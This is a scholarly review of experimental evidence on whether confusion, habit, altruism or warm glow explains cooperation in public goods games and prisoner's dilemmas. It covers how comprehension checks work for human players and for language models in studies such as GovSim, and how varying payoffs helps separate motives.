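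Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, trained their participants more thoroughly and let nobody play before answering ten control questions correctly. Wang and colleagues then asked how much a person who wants to earn the most in a one-shot game should contribute if the rest of her group contributes 30 units. The answer is nothing, and only 2.5 percent of participants in the first experiment and 4 percent in the second misunderstood. Participants contributed significantly more when playing with humans than with computers, and the mix of behavioural types also differed. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that social preferences, meaning concern for what happens to others, are crucial, and suggested that people who give to computers may mainly be following social norms.

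Two letters to the journal disputed this. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed to another question that Wang and colleagues had asked participants in the second experiment. The question, taken from a 2016 study by Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, was whether the contribution that earns a player most in a given round depends on what the others contribute. After passing the quiz, 74 percent still got it wrong. Wang and colleagues considered this question not directly relevant to whether people misunderstood the game, but Strømland and colleagues replied that someone who understands the game should answer both the quiz and this question correctly. They suggested that a player might know that contributing nothing earns her the most in a single round and still wrongly believe that her contribution can influence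 what the others do in that round.

Wording alone doesn't seem to explain the mistakes. In a repeated game it can pay to take account of other people's behaviour, but Burton-Chellew and Guérin's version of the question referred to a game "played for one round only", and three quarters of their participants still failed to answer it correctly. Strømland and colleagues also cited an earlier study by Fosgaard and others, in which about 40 percent of 2,042 participants gave a wrong answer to a question much like Wang and colleagues', although they too had passed a quiz. Confused participants in that study showed a different mix of behavioural types. Wang and colleagues had found no significant link between type and mistakes on the 2016 question, but with 72 participants they had little chance of detecting one.

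Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with fewer control questions, so it is unclear whether the extra training reduced confusion. They also noted that participants still gave substantial amounts to computers. In earlier work, they had paid people for correct answers to six questions about what is best for the individual and what is best for the group. They found substantial confusion about both, and the amount changed when they described the game as taking from a common pot instead of giving to it.

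Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*, maintained that researchers should not use confusion to explain cooperation in these experiments. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024), by other researchers, takes up this view. It reports that only 2.8 percent of participants said they had not fully understood the task, and that contributions were not spread evenly, as they would be if people chose at random. Neither observation rules out the kind of confusion that Burton-Chellew and his co-authors describe. A player who wrongly thinks it pays to match the others has no reason to say she is confused, and her contributions will not look random.

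### Does giving to a computer have to be a mistake?

Much of the case for confusion assumes that nobody who understood the game would give money to a computer. Houser and Kurzban mentioned several reasons this could be wrong. A student might want to save the experimenter money, or leave more for future participants. She might not want to look greedy to the experimenters, who could see what she did. Or she might not believe the instructions about the computers.

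Andreoni's rank payments help test whether people give to computers out of generosity towards the experimenter. His prizes came to a fixed total, so contributing could not save the experimenter money, and he still found a lot of giving that he attributed to confusion. His method tends to overstate confusion and Houser and Kurzban's tends to understate it, yet both studies found that it accounts for about half of cooperation. Generosity towards the experimenter is therefore unlikely to explain much of what people give to computers.

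Disbelief is harder to rule out, because some players may suspect that the computers are really people. But as Burton-Chellew and colleagues point out, players who distrust the instructions may equally suspect that their human partners are computers, in which case their giving to "humans" is weak evidence of kindness.

The most plausible alternative to confusion is habit. People who have learned to cooperate in daily life may do so automatically, even when nobody benefits. Burton-Chellew and colleagues cite a study in which people who agreed they had treated computers as if they were human also gave the computers more. Habit may also explain some cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Cooperative Behavior in the Ultimatum Game and Prisoner's Dilemma*, participants who knew their opponent was a computer cooperated 60 percent of the time when both players had contributed equally, compared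 with an average of 47 percent across 130 earlier one-shot experiments.

Habit could also explain some of the giving in Burton-Chellew and Guérin's data. In the first round with computers, 86 percent of the participants who later failed the question about payoffs gave something, as did 69 percent of those who later got it right. In the second round with computers, just before they answered, the figures were 77 and 49 percent. Participants who misunderstood the payoffs were more likely to give to computers, but about half of those who correctly answered that the best contribution does not depend on the others still gave something. Some of them may have guessed the answer, and others may have known that giving would cost them money.

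A habit of generosity does not explain everything, though. It should not weaken much when people see their own earnings, yet that is when giving to computers fell most. It should also be stronger when the instructions use the language of charity. But according to Fosgaard and Wengström, Ferraro and Vossler found that people gave less to groups of computers when contributions were called donations than when they were called investments. That makes sense if some players contribute because they expect a profit, since the word "investment" suggests one. Houser and Kurzban used the language of investment throughout their instructions and told people that good investment decisions could earn them a considerable amount of money.

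Even if giving to computers is mostly habit, it makes the experiments with human groups harder to interpret. As Burton-Chellew and colleagues note, a one-shot game with anonymous strangers in a laboratory is also far from everyday life, so people could be giving out of misplaced habit there too. Someone who gives to strangers out of habit may be pleasant to deal with, but her contribution does not show that she weighed their gain against her loss and decided it was worth the money.

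## How can one check that a player understands the game?

In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, most participants misjudged whether the best contribution depends on what others give, even after passing the quiz. This can happen because understanding a game has several levels. A player can recall the rules, use them to compute a payoff, know which choice earns the most for herself or for the group, and act on that knowledge. The table gives a sample question for each level, using the public goods game with four players, 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4.

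| Level | Sample question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling the rules | How much do you receive for each token that another player contributes? | 0.4 |
| Computing a payoff | You contribute 5 tokens and the others contribute 10, 10 and 15. What do you earn? | 31 |
| Knowing the best choice | The others contribute 35 tokens in total. Which contribution earns you the most? Which earns the group the most? | 0 for you, 20 for the group |
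| Using the knowledge | Your groupmates are computers, nobody collects their earnings, and your only aim is to earn as much as you can over ten rounds. What do you contribute this round? | 0, in every round |

The second question takes only arithmetic, 20 − 5 + 0.4 × 40. A player can answer it correctly without noticing that contributing nothing would have earned 34. To answer the third, the player has to compare choices or see that each token she gives costs her 0.6 whatever the others do. In the fourth, the player makes a decision in a setting that removes the usual reasons for kindness, so a contribution there suggests error or habit.

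People can also act well without being able to explain why, like the players in Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment who learned from their earnings to give less. A comprehension check that stops at the third level would classify them as confused.

### How the check can change the player

The third question is the most informative of the four and the most likely to affect how people then play. A player who has to repeat it until she gets it right learns that giving nothing earns her the most, even if she doesn't work out why. She may also infer that the experimenter considers giving nothing clever, although the half about the group hints at the opposite. The second question could also influence her, because she may use its example contributions as a starting point for her own.

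Roux and Thöni (2015), in *Do control questions influence behavior in experiments?*, varied the framing of the control question in a Cournot game, in which competing firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. They found no evidence that the framing influenced choices, in the first period or later. This is reassuring about ordinary control questions, but it is weaker evidence about questions that reveal the best choice in a public goods game, where players may be less sure what the experimenter expects of them.

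### Why dropping players who fail can mislead

Analysing only the players who passed may create a difference between treatments where none exists, even if the same share of players fails in each. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) showed this for manipulation checks in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*. A manipulation check is a question, usually put to subjects after a treatment, that tests whether they took it in. They found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that had dropped subjects in a similar way.

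The example in their proof can be restated as a cooperation game. Suppose a third of players always cooperate, but pass the check only if they have played with computers. Another third never cooperate, and pass only if they have played with people. The rest never cooperate and always pass. The type of partner has no effect on anyone's choice, and two thirds of players pass in each treatment. But among those who pass, nobody cooperates with people and half cooperate with computers.

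The example is extreme, but Aronow and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they repeated a survey about a nuclear strike on a terrorist weapons laboratory. The treatments varied how much more effective nuclear weapons would be than conventional ones. Failure rates were almost the same when the two were equally effective (6.4 percent) and when nuclear weapons had a large advantage (7.5 percent). But women made up about 25 percent of those who failed in the first case and 64 percent in the second. When Aronow and colleagues kept the people who failed, whom the original survey had dropped, responses to a moderate advantage became almost indistinguishable from responses to a large one, because some people had read "moderate" as "large." The original survey's main conclusion became stronger.

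They also worked out how much one can learn from the data about people who would pass under any treatment. Suppose 25 percent of players fail in each of two treatments, and 60 percent of those who pass the first treatment cooperate. Up to a third of those who passed (25/75) might have failed under the other treatment, so the cooperation rate in the first treatment among people who would pass both could be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent. With a failure rate of 5 percent, the range shrinks to 58 to 63 percent. If half of the players fail, the rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

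Checks that come before the treatment avoid this problem, because the treatment cannot yet affect who passes. Dropping people who fail limits the findings to players who can pass, but the comparison between treatments remains fair. In an experiment on confusion, researchers would ask players about the rules common to all treatments before telling them whether their partners are people or computers. Sometimes the treatment is itself an explanation, like the paragraph that Granulo and colleagues gave to half of their students. Understanding is then an outcome, so researchers should report it for everybody and not use it to choose whom to analyse.

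### Checks on language models

Until 2024, most researchers who had language models play games assumed that the models understood the instructions. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) tested this assumption in *Nicer Than Humans*, using Llama2, Llama3 and GPT-3.5, all since superseded. The models played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt included the payoffs and the player's aim, which was to score as many points as possible in the long run.

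Fontana and colleagues tested a model's understanding with three groups of questions. The first covered the rules, such as the lowest payoff a player could get in a round, the permitted actions, and the payoff for a given pair of moves. The second covered time, including the current round number and what a player had done in an earlier round. The third covered the state of the game, meaning how often each player had chosen an action and how many points each had. In three games against opponents who moved at random, the researchers asked the model these questions in every round instead of asking it for a move. The model answered most types of question with 80 to 100 percent accuracy.

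These scores depend on the prompt as well as the model. An early version of the prompt did not state the players' running totals, and Llama2 did badly on questions about them because it had to add up the whole history. When Fontana and colleagues put the totals in the prompt, Llama2 answered those questions almost perfectly. They kept revising the prompt until Llama2 did well, then used the same one for the other two models. This is a sensible way to make a game clear, but it meant that the questions about totals tested reading rather than adding. None of the questions reached the third level, since the models never had to say which move would earn the most.

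Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, used the same question templates to screen models for a different game. In that game, two agents each chose a word, and both earned 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they did not. The researchers created 100 agents with random memories of up to three past rounds and put every question to each agent. The table shows the share of correct answers.

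| Question | Phi-4 | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled) | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for a given pair of choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| A player's choice in a given round | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| A player's points in a given round | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| How often a player made a given choice | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| A player's total points | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

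All four models were perfect or nearly perfect on the remaining questions, which covered the highest and lowest payoffs, the permitted actions and the current round. Llama therefore averages 0.90 across all nine measures, even though it miscounted choices in a very short memory about a third of the time. Flint and colleagues found that models often confused the two players or added their choices together. They judged that all four understood the prompt well and kept them in the study.

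Whether counting errors matter depends on the game. An agent trying to match its partner has good reason to count which words partners have used recently, so mistakes could affect how a population of Llama agents settles on a word. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma there is nothing to count. A comprehension score is therefore useful only when it tests facts the player needs to choose well. The payoff score of 0.82 is more worrying than it looks, because the game has only one payoff rule.

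### Probing the skills that cooperation needs

A player can know every rule and still be unable to work out their consequences over several months or rounds. Researchers test this ability with capability probes, separate tasks that require the same skills as the main game. The best-known probes come from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*.

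In one version of GovSim, five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons. The group can therefore catch half the fish each month, or 10 tons each when the lake is full, without shrinking the stock. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and pollution in a river, use the same mathematics.

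The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all twelve months in 53 percent of its runs. Of the 13 models in the main results, eight kept it going for less than two months on average. When the lake collapsed in the first month, each agent ended up with 20 tons on average, while taking ten tons a month would have given it 120 over the year. Greed alone poorly explains the collapse, because a selfish fisher who cared about the whole year would also have wanted the lake to last, though it might still have taken a lot at once if it expected the others to.

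Piatti and colleagues tested models on four skills, using 150 problems with varying numbers for each. In the first test, models had to predict next month's stock if every fisher caught a given amount. With 60 tons in the lake and five catches of 8, for example, the answer is 40. In the second, they had to answer "how many tons of fish would you catch this month?", and any answer up to the sustainable limit counted as correct. In the third, they had to give the largest catch per fisher that would keep the stock from shrinking, assuming that everyone caught the same amount. The fourth was the same as the third but without that assumption.

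The researchers then compared each model's accuracy with how long its resource lasted. They reported R², the share of the variation in survival time between models that a straight-line fit accounts for:

| Skill | R² with survival time |
|---|---|
| Predicting next month's stock | 0.69 |
| Choosing a sustainable catch | 0.92 |
| Computing the limit, equal catches assumed | 0.76 |
| Computing the limit, no assumption given | 0.82 |

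The strongest result, an R² of 0.92, is the least useful for diagnosis. Naming a catch is a choice, so the result mostly shows that models that take little fish in a single question also take little in the game. An incompetent model and a greedy one could both fail this probe. Piatti and colleagues interpret the fourth probe as a test of whether a model forms beliefs about the other agents, but the question refers to what "each fisherman" can catch, which nearly supplies the missing assumption.

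The other correlations are hard to interpret too. Larger models tend to be better at many things, so a skill could predict survival without causing it. Eight of the models are also clustered near one month, so the fit depends heavily on the few that did better.

An experiment with the prompt gives stronger evidence that lack of skill was part of the problem. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory stating the current limit and warning that the resource would shrink if everyone exceeded it. Average survival time rose by four months. The sentence did the calculation for the agents, but it could also have worked as a hint to show restraint. Piatti and colleagues took the idea from moral philosophy, where asking "What if everybody does that?" is a test of whether an act is right.

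*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) uses the same simulation, GovSim, again with five copies of one model over twelve simulated months. It also considers that agents may fail because they cannot predict the long-term consequences of their actions. The original scores come from models that are now far behind the best, so GovSim is more useful for its method than for its ranking of models.

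### What passing does and does not rule out

A player who passes a check could produce the tested fact when asked. If she makes a bad choice at about the same time, ignorance of that fact is not the reason, but she may still have failed to use what she knows.

Llama-3-70B computed the sustainable limit correctly in 97 to 100 percent of problems when told to assume equal catches, yet its resource never survived beyond the first month. In two of the three scenarios it also predicted next month's stock poorly, which might explain the collapse. But in the pasture scenario it predicted the stock correctly 76 percent of the time and still chose a sustainable number of sheep in none of the 150 problems. It could apparently calculate the limit when asked, but did not do so, or was not disposed to, when deciding how much to take.

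A player's understanding is also harder to judge in a long game. Fontana and colleagues had Llama2 play 100 rounds against an opponent that always defected. Since cooperation could gain nothing, this works as a test of the fourth level. When the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, Llama2 soon began to defect and kept defecting. When it contained the full history, Llama2 also turned to defection within about ten rounds, but then drifted back and was cooperating fully after round 50. Fontana and colleagues suggest that the model both leaned towards cooperation and had trouble with long prompts. The leaning cannot be the whole explanation, because a shorter history was enough to stop the drift. An observer who saw only the second half of the long game might have concluded that Llama2 was very forgiving.

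Rare errors also matter in long games. If a player makes the right move 98 percent of the time and her errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 100 rounds is 87 percent. Against a partner who never forgives a defection, one error can end cooperation for good, so a player who scores 98 percent on a comprehension check can still do badly in a long game.

Failing a check is also inconclusive. Even the best models in GovSim chose a sustainable catch in at most 30 percent of the single questions, yet some of them kept the resource going for most of the year once they could talk to each other. A player may also fail a question because of the arithmetic or wording and still know enough to choose well.

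To tell whether a player is failing to use its knowledge or is unwilling to, a researcher needs a task in which using it benefits only that player. In GovSim, for example, a researcher could give one agent a lake to itself for twelve months. The best plan would be to catch 50 tons in each of the first eleven months and all 100 in the last, for a total of 650. Nobody else gains or loses, so an agent whose goal is to catch as much as possible over the year lacks foresight if it empties the lake in the first month. If an agent manages its own lake well but ruins a shared one, the cause is different and may involve its motives or what it expects the others to do.

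### A minimal protocol

Human players should answer questions about shared rules and payoffs before anyone learns which treatment they are in. The numbers in the examples should vary at random from player to player, so that they do not bias everyone in the same direction. Players can have more than one attempt, but the researcher should keep the first answers, because later ones partly measure what the quiz has taught. Questions about the best choice are safer after the last decision of the main game. A few rounds with computers can test whether players use what they know. Half of the players should do these rounds before the main game, since Burton-Chellew and colleagues found that the order affects how much people give to computers.

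A researcher can question a language model during a game without teaching it anything it could use in later rounds. A model normally carries nothing over from one request to the next except its context, the text it receives each time. The researcher can therefore copy the context at any point, replace the request for a move with a question, record the answer and discard the copy. The game then continues from the original context, which doesn't contain the question. Fontana and colleagues' method suits this procedure because it also puts questions in place of the request for a move. The questions should come at several points, for example in rounds 1, 10, 50 and 100, with the same instructions, length of history and allowance for reasoning as the moves themselves.

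Asking the same questions in a fresh context, without the history, shows whether the length of the game causes the trouble. Researchers can also leave a question in the running game and compare the model's play with its play in games that have no question. If the model plays better after answering, it probably had the knowledge and was not using it, though the question may also have hinted at what the researcher wanted. Changing the numbers and the story guards against mistaking a memorised answer to a famous game for understanding.

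A report of such a check should include the exact questions and the score, with its margin of error, for each level and each point in the game. With 150 problems, a score near one half is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. The report should also state how many times the researchers rewrote the prompt and which model they tested it on, because a prompt tuned to one model may suit another less well. Researchers should set any pass mark before they see the results. The main analysis should include everyone who played. If a separate analysis leaves out players who failed a check given after the treatment, it should give the range of possible results for players who would pass with or without the treatment.

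## What do changes in the payoffs reveal about motive?

A comprehension check can show that a player knows what cooperation costs her, but not whether the cost affects her choice. A researcher can test that by changing the cost. In the simplest design, only the money changes, while the rules, wording, and numbers of rounds and players stay the same.

As the earlier example showed, tripling every payoff does not separate a careless egoist from an altruist. Selective changes can do so, because each motive attaches to a different part of the payoffs. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998), in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, wrote down what a contributed token is worth to a player, compared with keeping it:

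m − 1 + g + a × m(n − 1).

Here m is the MPCR, n is the number of players and a is again the weight on every other player's money. The term g is warm glow, a pleasure in giving that does not depend on how much good the gift does. A player who makes no errors contributes everything if the sum is positive and nothing if it is negative. A player with logit errors contributes more on average as the sum rises. The table gives the predictions for an MPCR below 1.

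| Change | Flawless egoist | Egoist who makes errors | Altruist who makes errors | Warm-glow giver who makes errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving costs the giver less | No change | Gives more | Gives more | Gives more |
| Others gain more, at the same cost to the giver | No change | No change | Gives more | No change |
| More people gain, at the same cost to the giver | No change | No change | Gives more | No change |

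### Raising the return and enlarging the group

The standard experiment raises the MPCR. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, used groups of 4 and 10 with an MPCR of 0.3 or 0.75, and people contributed more at the higher value. Three of the four explanations predict this, so the result can't distinguish among them. In a group of four, moving from 0.3 to 0.75 cuts the giver's net cost per token from 0.70 to 0.25 and raises what the other three receive in total from 0.90 to 2.25.

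Changing the group size while holding the MPCR fixed is more informative, because the giver's cost stays the same while the number of people who benefit changes. Isaac and Walker found no statistically reliable effect between 4 and 10 players. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, tested groups of up to 100, mostly with students who played for course credit in rounds lasting several days. Groups of 40 and 100 came closer to the best outcome for the group than groups of 4 and 10, contrary to the common belief that large groups free-ride more.

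Anderson and colleagues fitted their model to the cash experiments from both studies, using the last five of the ten rounds. At an MPCR of 0.3, average contributions were 6 percent of tokens in groups of 4, 23 percent in groups of 10 and 58 percent in groups of 40. Anderson and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.067 on every other person's money and a significant amount of error, and found no significant warm-glow effect.

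With Anderson and colleagues' estimates, the formula gives contributions of 7, 19 and 63 percent for groups of 4, 10 and 40, close to the observed ones. With the same errors but no altruism, the figures would be 6, 15 and 7 percent, so error alone could account for a good part of the rise between 4 and 10 players. Players in the groups of 10 had 25 tokens each, against 62 in the groups of 4, so a careless choice cost them less. Error cannot explain the jump at 40 players, but the data for that size come from only three groups. The model also fails at an MPCR of 0.75, where it implies a rise from 42 to 56 percent between groups of 4 and 10, while the data, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, show no group-size effect.

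### Separating the giver's cost from the others' gain

A cleaner design splits the MPCR into two numbers, the return to the giver and the return to each other member. In *Private costs and public benefits*, Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) gave each of 32 students 25 tokens in each of ten situations. A token was worth 5 cents if kept. If contributed, it returned 2 or 4 cents to the giver, for a net cost of 3 cents or 1 cent, and paid each other member between 2 and 12 cents. Nobody learned what others had done, and a die decided which of the ten decisions counted. The table shows the average number of tokens contributed.

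| Group and cost per token | Others get 2 cents each | 4 cents | 6 cents | 12 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, 3 cents | – | – | 7.7 | – |
| Two players, 1 cent | 6.7 | 12.4 | 11.7 | 14.5 |
| Four players, 3 cents | 4.9 | – | 10.5 | – |
| Four players, 1 cent | 10.7 | 10.6 | 14.3 | – |

The giver's cost had the strongest effect on contributions, as both error and altruism predict. But contributions also generally rose when others gained more at the same cost, which error and warm glow do not predict. When Goeree and colleagues estimated altruism and error together, the weight on other people's money was 0.10, so the average student would give up at most 10 cents to bring someone else a dollar. A model with warm glow and no altruism fitted worse, and warm glow was statistically insignificant when they included both motives.

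Altruism is therefore detectable in these data, but it explains less of the giving than one might expect. An egoist with the same estimated error would contribute 5.4 tokens when giving cost 3 cents and 9.6 when it cost 1 cent. Across the ten situations, the egoist would average 8.4 tokens, while the students averaged 10.4. By this estimate, about four fifths of the giving was noise, more than the half that Andreoni, like Houser and Kurzban, attributed to confusion. The figure is probably too high, because "error" in this model covers everything the other terms leave out, and using a single altruism weight for all 32 students turns real differences between them into noise. When Goeree and colleagues gave each student a separate weight, leaving out three who had contributed nothing in any situation, the estimates ran from about −0.5 to just under 0.5.

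The students also cared how the benefit was spread. They gave 14.5 tokens when one other person received 12 cents, but 10.6 when three people received 4 cents each, also 12 in total. A fixed weight on other people's money predicts the same contribution in both cases. Goeree and colleagues got a better fit from a formula in which the value of helping depends on how much each side already has, and it also did better when they applied it to new groups of 12.

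The same change in payoffs can lead some people to give more and others to give less. *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) reports experiments on whether people's altruistic choices are consistent enough for economists to treat them as ordinary preferences. Participants divided tokens that could be worth more to one person than to the other. By Goeree and colleagues' account, about half the participants fitted the selfish description, about a third equalised earnings, and another 20 percent gave most tokens to whoever gained most from them. If someone has 100 tokens, each worth 1 to her, and their value to the recipient rises from 1 to 3, a person who equalises earnings cuts her gift from 50 tokens to 25, which leaves both with 75. Someone who wants the largest total now gives away all 100. The average gift across such people could stay flat even if nearly everyone had taken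 the payoffs into account.

### Games in which mistakes look different from kindness

In all these games, giving nothing is the selfish choice, so every error looks generous. But if the marginal per capita return (MPCR) is above 1, contributing everything is best for both the player and the group. Errors can then only reduce what the player gives, and ordinary selfishness cannot explain a low contribution.

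Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993), in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, built this check into the game. Each contributed token paid every member of a group of four the same amount, V, which was 3, 6, 10 or 15 depending on the session. A kept token had a private value between 1 and 20, redrawn for each player every round. When the private value was below V, the player earned more by giving the token than by keeping it. When it was between V and 4V, the player faced a social dilemma. When it was above 4V, which happened only when V was 3, the token was worth more to the player than to the whole group, so hardly any altruist would want to give it.

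Players kept their tokens in only 4 percent of the cases in which giving would have earned them more. Contributions that cost more than the group gained were about as rare, and among experienced players they happened once in 129 chances. These two rates measure carelessness without assuming anything about how much people care for each other. When giving cost the player money but gained the group more than that cost, players gave much less than in earlier studies. When a kept token was worth 3.33 times what a contributed one returned to the giver, equivalent to an MPCR of 0.3, they contributed at about the same rate as they made these errors.

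How much altruism is left depends on how one models the errors. With a constant error rate, the rule that best fitted the choices was to give whenever the kept token was worth at most 1.1 times V. When Palfrey and Prisbrey instead let errors be more common near the point of indifference, the estimated point was 1.64 times V for inexperienced players and 1.40 for experienced ones. If altruism alone explained these three figures, they would imply weights of 0.03, 0.21 and 0.13, respectively, on each other player's money.

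*Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments* (Palfrey and Prisbrey, 1997) found a small warm glow that varied between people, and rejected altruism. This seems to contradict the estimates from the group-size data. Anderson and colleagues reply that the two accounts hardly differ in this design. A warm glow worth 2.2 units predicts that people will give when their private value is at most V + 2.2, and their own altruism estimate puts that limit at 1.2V. Only three of the experiment's combinations of V and private value fall between the two limits. The distinction matters more in large groups, where altruism should have a bigger effect but the effect of warm glow should stay the same.

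The variation in payoffs may also have changed how people played. In an extra session with the same procedures and students, Palfrey and Prisbrey gave everyone the same fixed value, and the familiar pattern of high but then falling contributions returned. Perhaps a new value each round keeps players' attention on the trade-off. Palfrey and Prisbrey also tested whether keeping other people's values secret prevented players from building a reputation, but revealing the values made no noticeable difference. They admitted that they did not know the cause.

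In a 1992 experiment by Saijo and Yamaguchi, which Palfrey and Prisbrey discuss, players contributed only 58 percent of their tokens even though contributing everything was best for each of them. Palfrey and Prisbrey's players contributed 96 percent in comparable cases. Saijo and Yamaguchi's groups had seven members and only 20 seconds for each decision, so haste might explain some of the gap. Spite might too, because a player who wants to finish ahead of the others has a reason to hold back tokens even when contributing them would earn more.

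Another control sets the payoffs so that a selfish player does best by contributing some of her tokens but not all. In one example, four players have 20 tokens each. The first token a player keeps is worth 2, each further one is worth 0.1 less, and each token contributed returns 0.85 to every player. A selfish player keeps 12 tokens, because the thirteenth would be worth only 0.8 to her, and contributes 8. If the value falls by 0.2 per token kept instead, she contributes 14. In both versions, the group earns most when everyone contributes all 20. Careless choices pull the average contribution towards 10 tokens, which is above the selfish optimum in the first version and below it in the second, whereas generosity raises contributions in both.

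Anderson and colleagues describe similar results from a related game, in which the returns from the common pot diminish as it grows. In experiments by Isaac and Walker, total contributions were above the selfish prediction when that prediction was low, below it when it was high, and close to it when it was about half of what people had. Altruism cannot explain contributions below the selfish prediction. But in that game, a selfish player's best contribution depends on what she expects the others to give, so wrong expectations could also affect the results. The example with the kept tokens avoids this problem because her best choice there does not depend on the others.

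### Greed and fear in the prisoner's dilemma

Researchers label the four payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the punishment of mutual defection, and S for the sucker's payoff of a lone cooperator. Greed is T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator. Fear is P − S, the loss from cooperating with a defector. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist, combined the four into an index of how cooperative a game should be:

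K = (R − P)/(T − S).

K is the gain from mutual cooperation, R − P, as a share of the whole spread of payoffs, which is the sum of that gain, greed and fear. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, greed is 2, fear is 1 and K is 2/5, or 0.4. If T falls to 3.5, greed falls to 0.5, fear stays at 1 and K rises to 2/3.5, or 0.57. Because greed and fear are added together in the denominator, K does not distinguish a game with a lot of greed from one with a lot of fear.

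The next table shows what percentage of the time the careless egoist, the altruist and the reciprocator from the earlier example cooperate after such changes, if their expectations stay fixed. All three cooperate 30 percent of the time in the original game.

| T, R, P, S | R − P | Greed | Fear | K | Egoist | Altruist | Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
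| 3.5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.57 | 40 | 54 | 46 |
| 4.5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.44 | 33 | 37 | 35 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 33 | 37 | 42 |
| 6, 4, 1, 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 30 | 43 | 30 |

Cutting the temptation payoff (T) raises cooperation for all three, so a rise alone does not identify a motive. Raising T and the reward for mutual cooperation (R) by the same amount is more useful. This keeps the cost of cooperating the same but increases the partner's gain from it, and only the altruist responds to that change.

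The reciprocator cooperates more in the fourth game than in the third, although K is the same in both. She expects her partner to defect 70 percent of the time, so the sucker's payoff matters more to her than the temptation. For a player who puts no weight on the partner's money, reducing greed by a euro matters in proportion to the chance that the partner cooperates, and reducing fear by a euro matters in proportion to the chance that he defects. A strong response to fear is therefore mainly evidence about what she expects. Some of these differences also take a lot of data to detect, since a researcher needs roughly 700 choices in each game to reliably distinguish cooperation rates of 30 and 37 percent.

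*The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 1,993 people. One varied the payoffs independently for the same person, and another did so between different people. The most robust result was that cooperation increases with R − P. If greed and fear stay constant, an egoist who merely makes mistakes has no reason to respond to R − P, so the result favours some concern for the joint outcome. In the two experiments that Goeree, Holt and Palfrey analysed, cooperation was also somewhat higher, as expected, in Cooper and colleagues' game, where K was 0.45, than in Andreoni and Miller's, where it was 0.25. But those experiments differed in more than their payoffs.

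A change in the payoffs can also raise trust, because the partner sees it too. In a population of reciprocators whose expectations come to match behaviour, the 46 percent in the table for T at 3.5 would rise to about 94 percent.

### When nothing changes

Raising the benefits of cooperation sometimes has no visible effect on how much people cooperate. Struwe, Blanco and Walker note in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* that earlier evidence came from people who made several decisions or considered several scenarios. They instead had each person make a single decision and compared people who faced different benefits. In more than 2,000 observations, online and in the laboratory, they found no significant response to larger benefits. The University of Innsbruck's *One-time Cooperation Decisions Unaffected by Increased Benefits to Society* reports that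 average cooperation stayed at around 40 percent among both students and the general public.

Taken alone, the result suggests that people neither weigh the good their gift does nor make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more. It is hard to reconcile with the responses that Goeree and colleagues found, but their students had all ten situations on one handout and changed 18 percent of their answers before handing it in. People who can compare payoffs may notice a difference that means little to someone who sees only one. Seeing the payoffs vary may also suggest to people that the experimenter expects their answers to vary. Giving each person a single decision avoids that hint but makes it harder for them to judge whether a return is high or low. Opposite responses, like those of Andreoni and Miller's equalisers and maximisers, could also cancel out in the average.

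Players may also fail to respond to a change in payoffs simply because it does not cross the point at which they would switch. An egoist who makes no mistakes gives nothing at an MPCR of either 0.3 or 0.75. In a group of four, an altruist who values others' money as much as her own gives everything at both. Neither responds to the change, even though both understand the payoffs.

The range therefore needs to include games in which self-interest and concern for the group should lead to the same choice. In the four-player game with 20 tokens each, an MPCR of 1.2 makes giving profitable for the giver. At 0.1, a player who contributes all 20 tokens brings the group only 8 in total. Both an egoist and anyone who wants the group to do well should give at 1.2 and keep their tokens at 0.1. An agent that gives everything at 0.1, 0.4 and 1.2 is not pursuing the joint benefit. It may be following a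 rule such as "always contribute", ignoring the numbers, or unable to work out what they imply. An agent that gives nothing even at 1.2 could be spiteful, or it could also be ignoring or misunderstanding the numbers.

Comprehension questions and a task that affects nobody else can separate these explanations, as in GovSim. If the agent plays alone and invests when each token returns 1.2 but keeps its tokens when each returns 0.4, its fixed choice in the group game looks like a policy. Otherwise, we can infer little about its motive from that choice.

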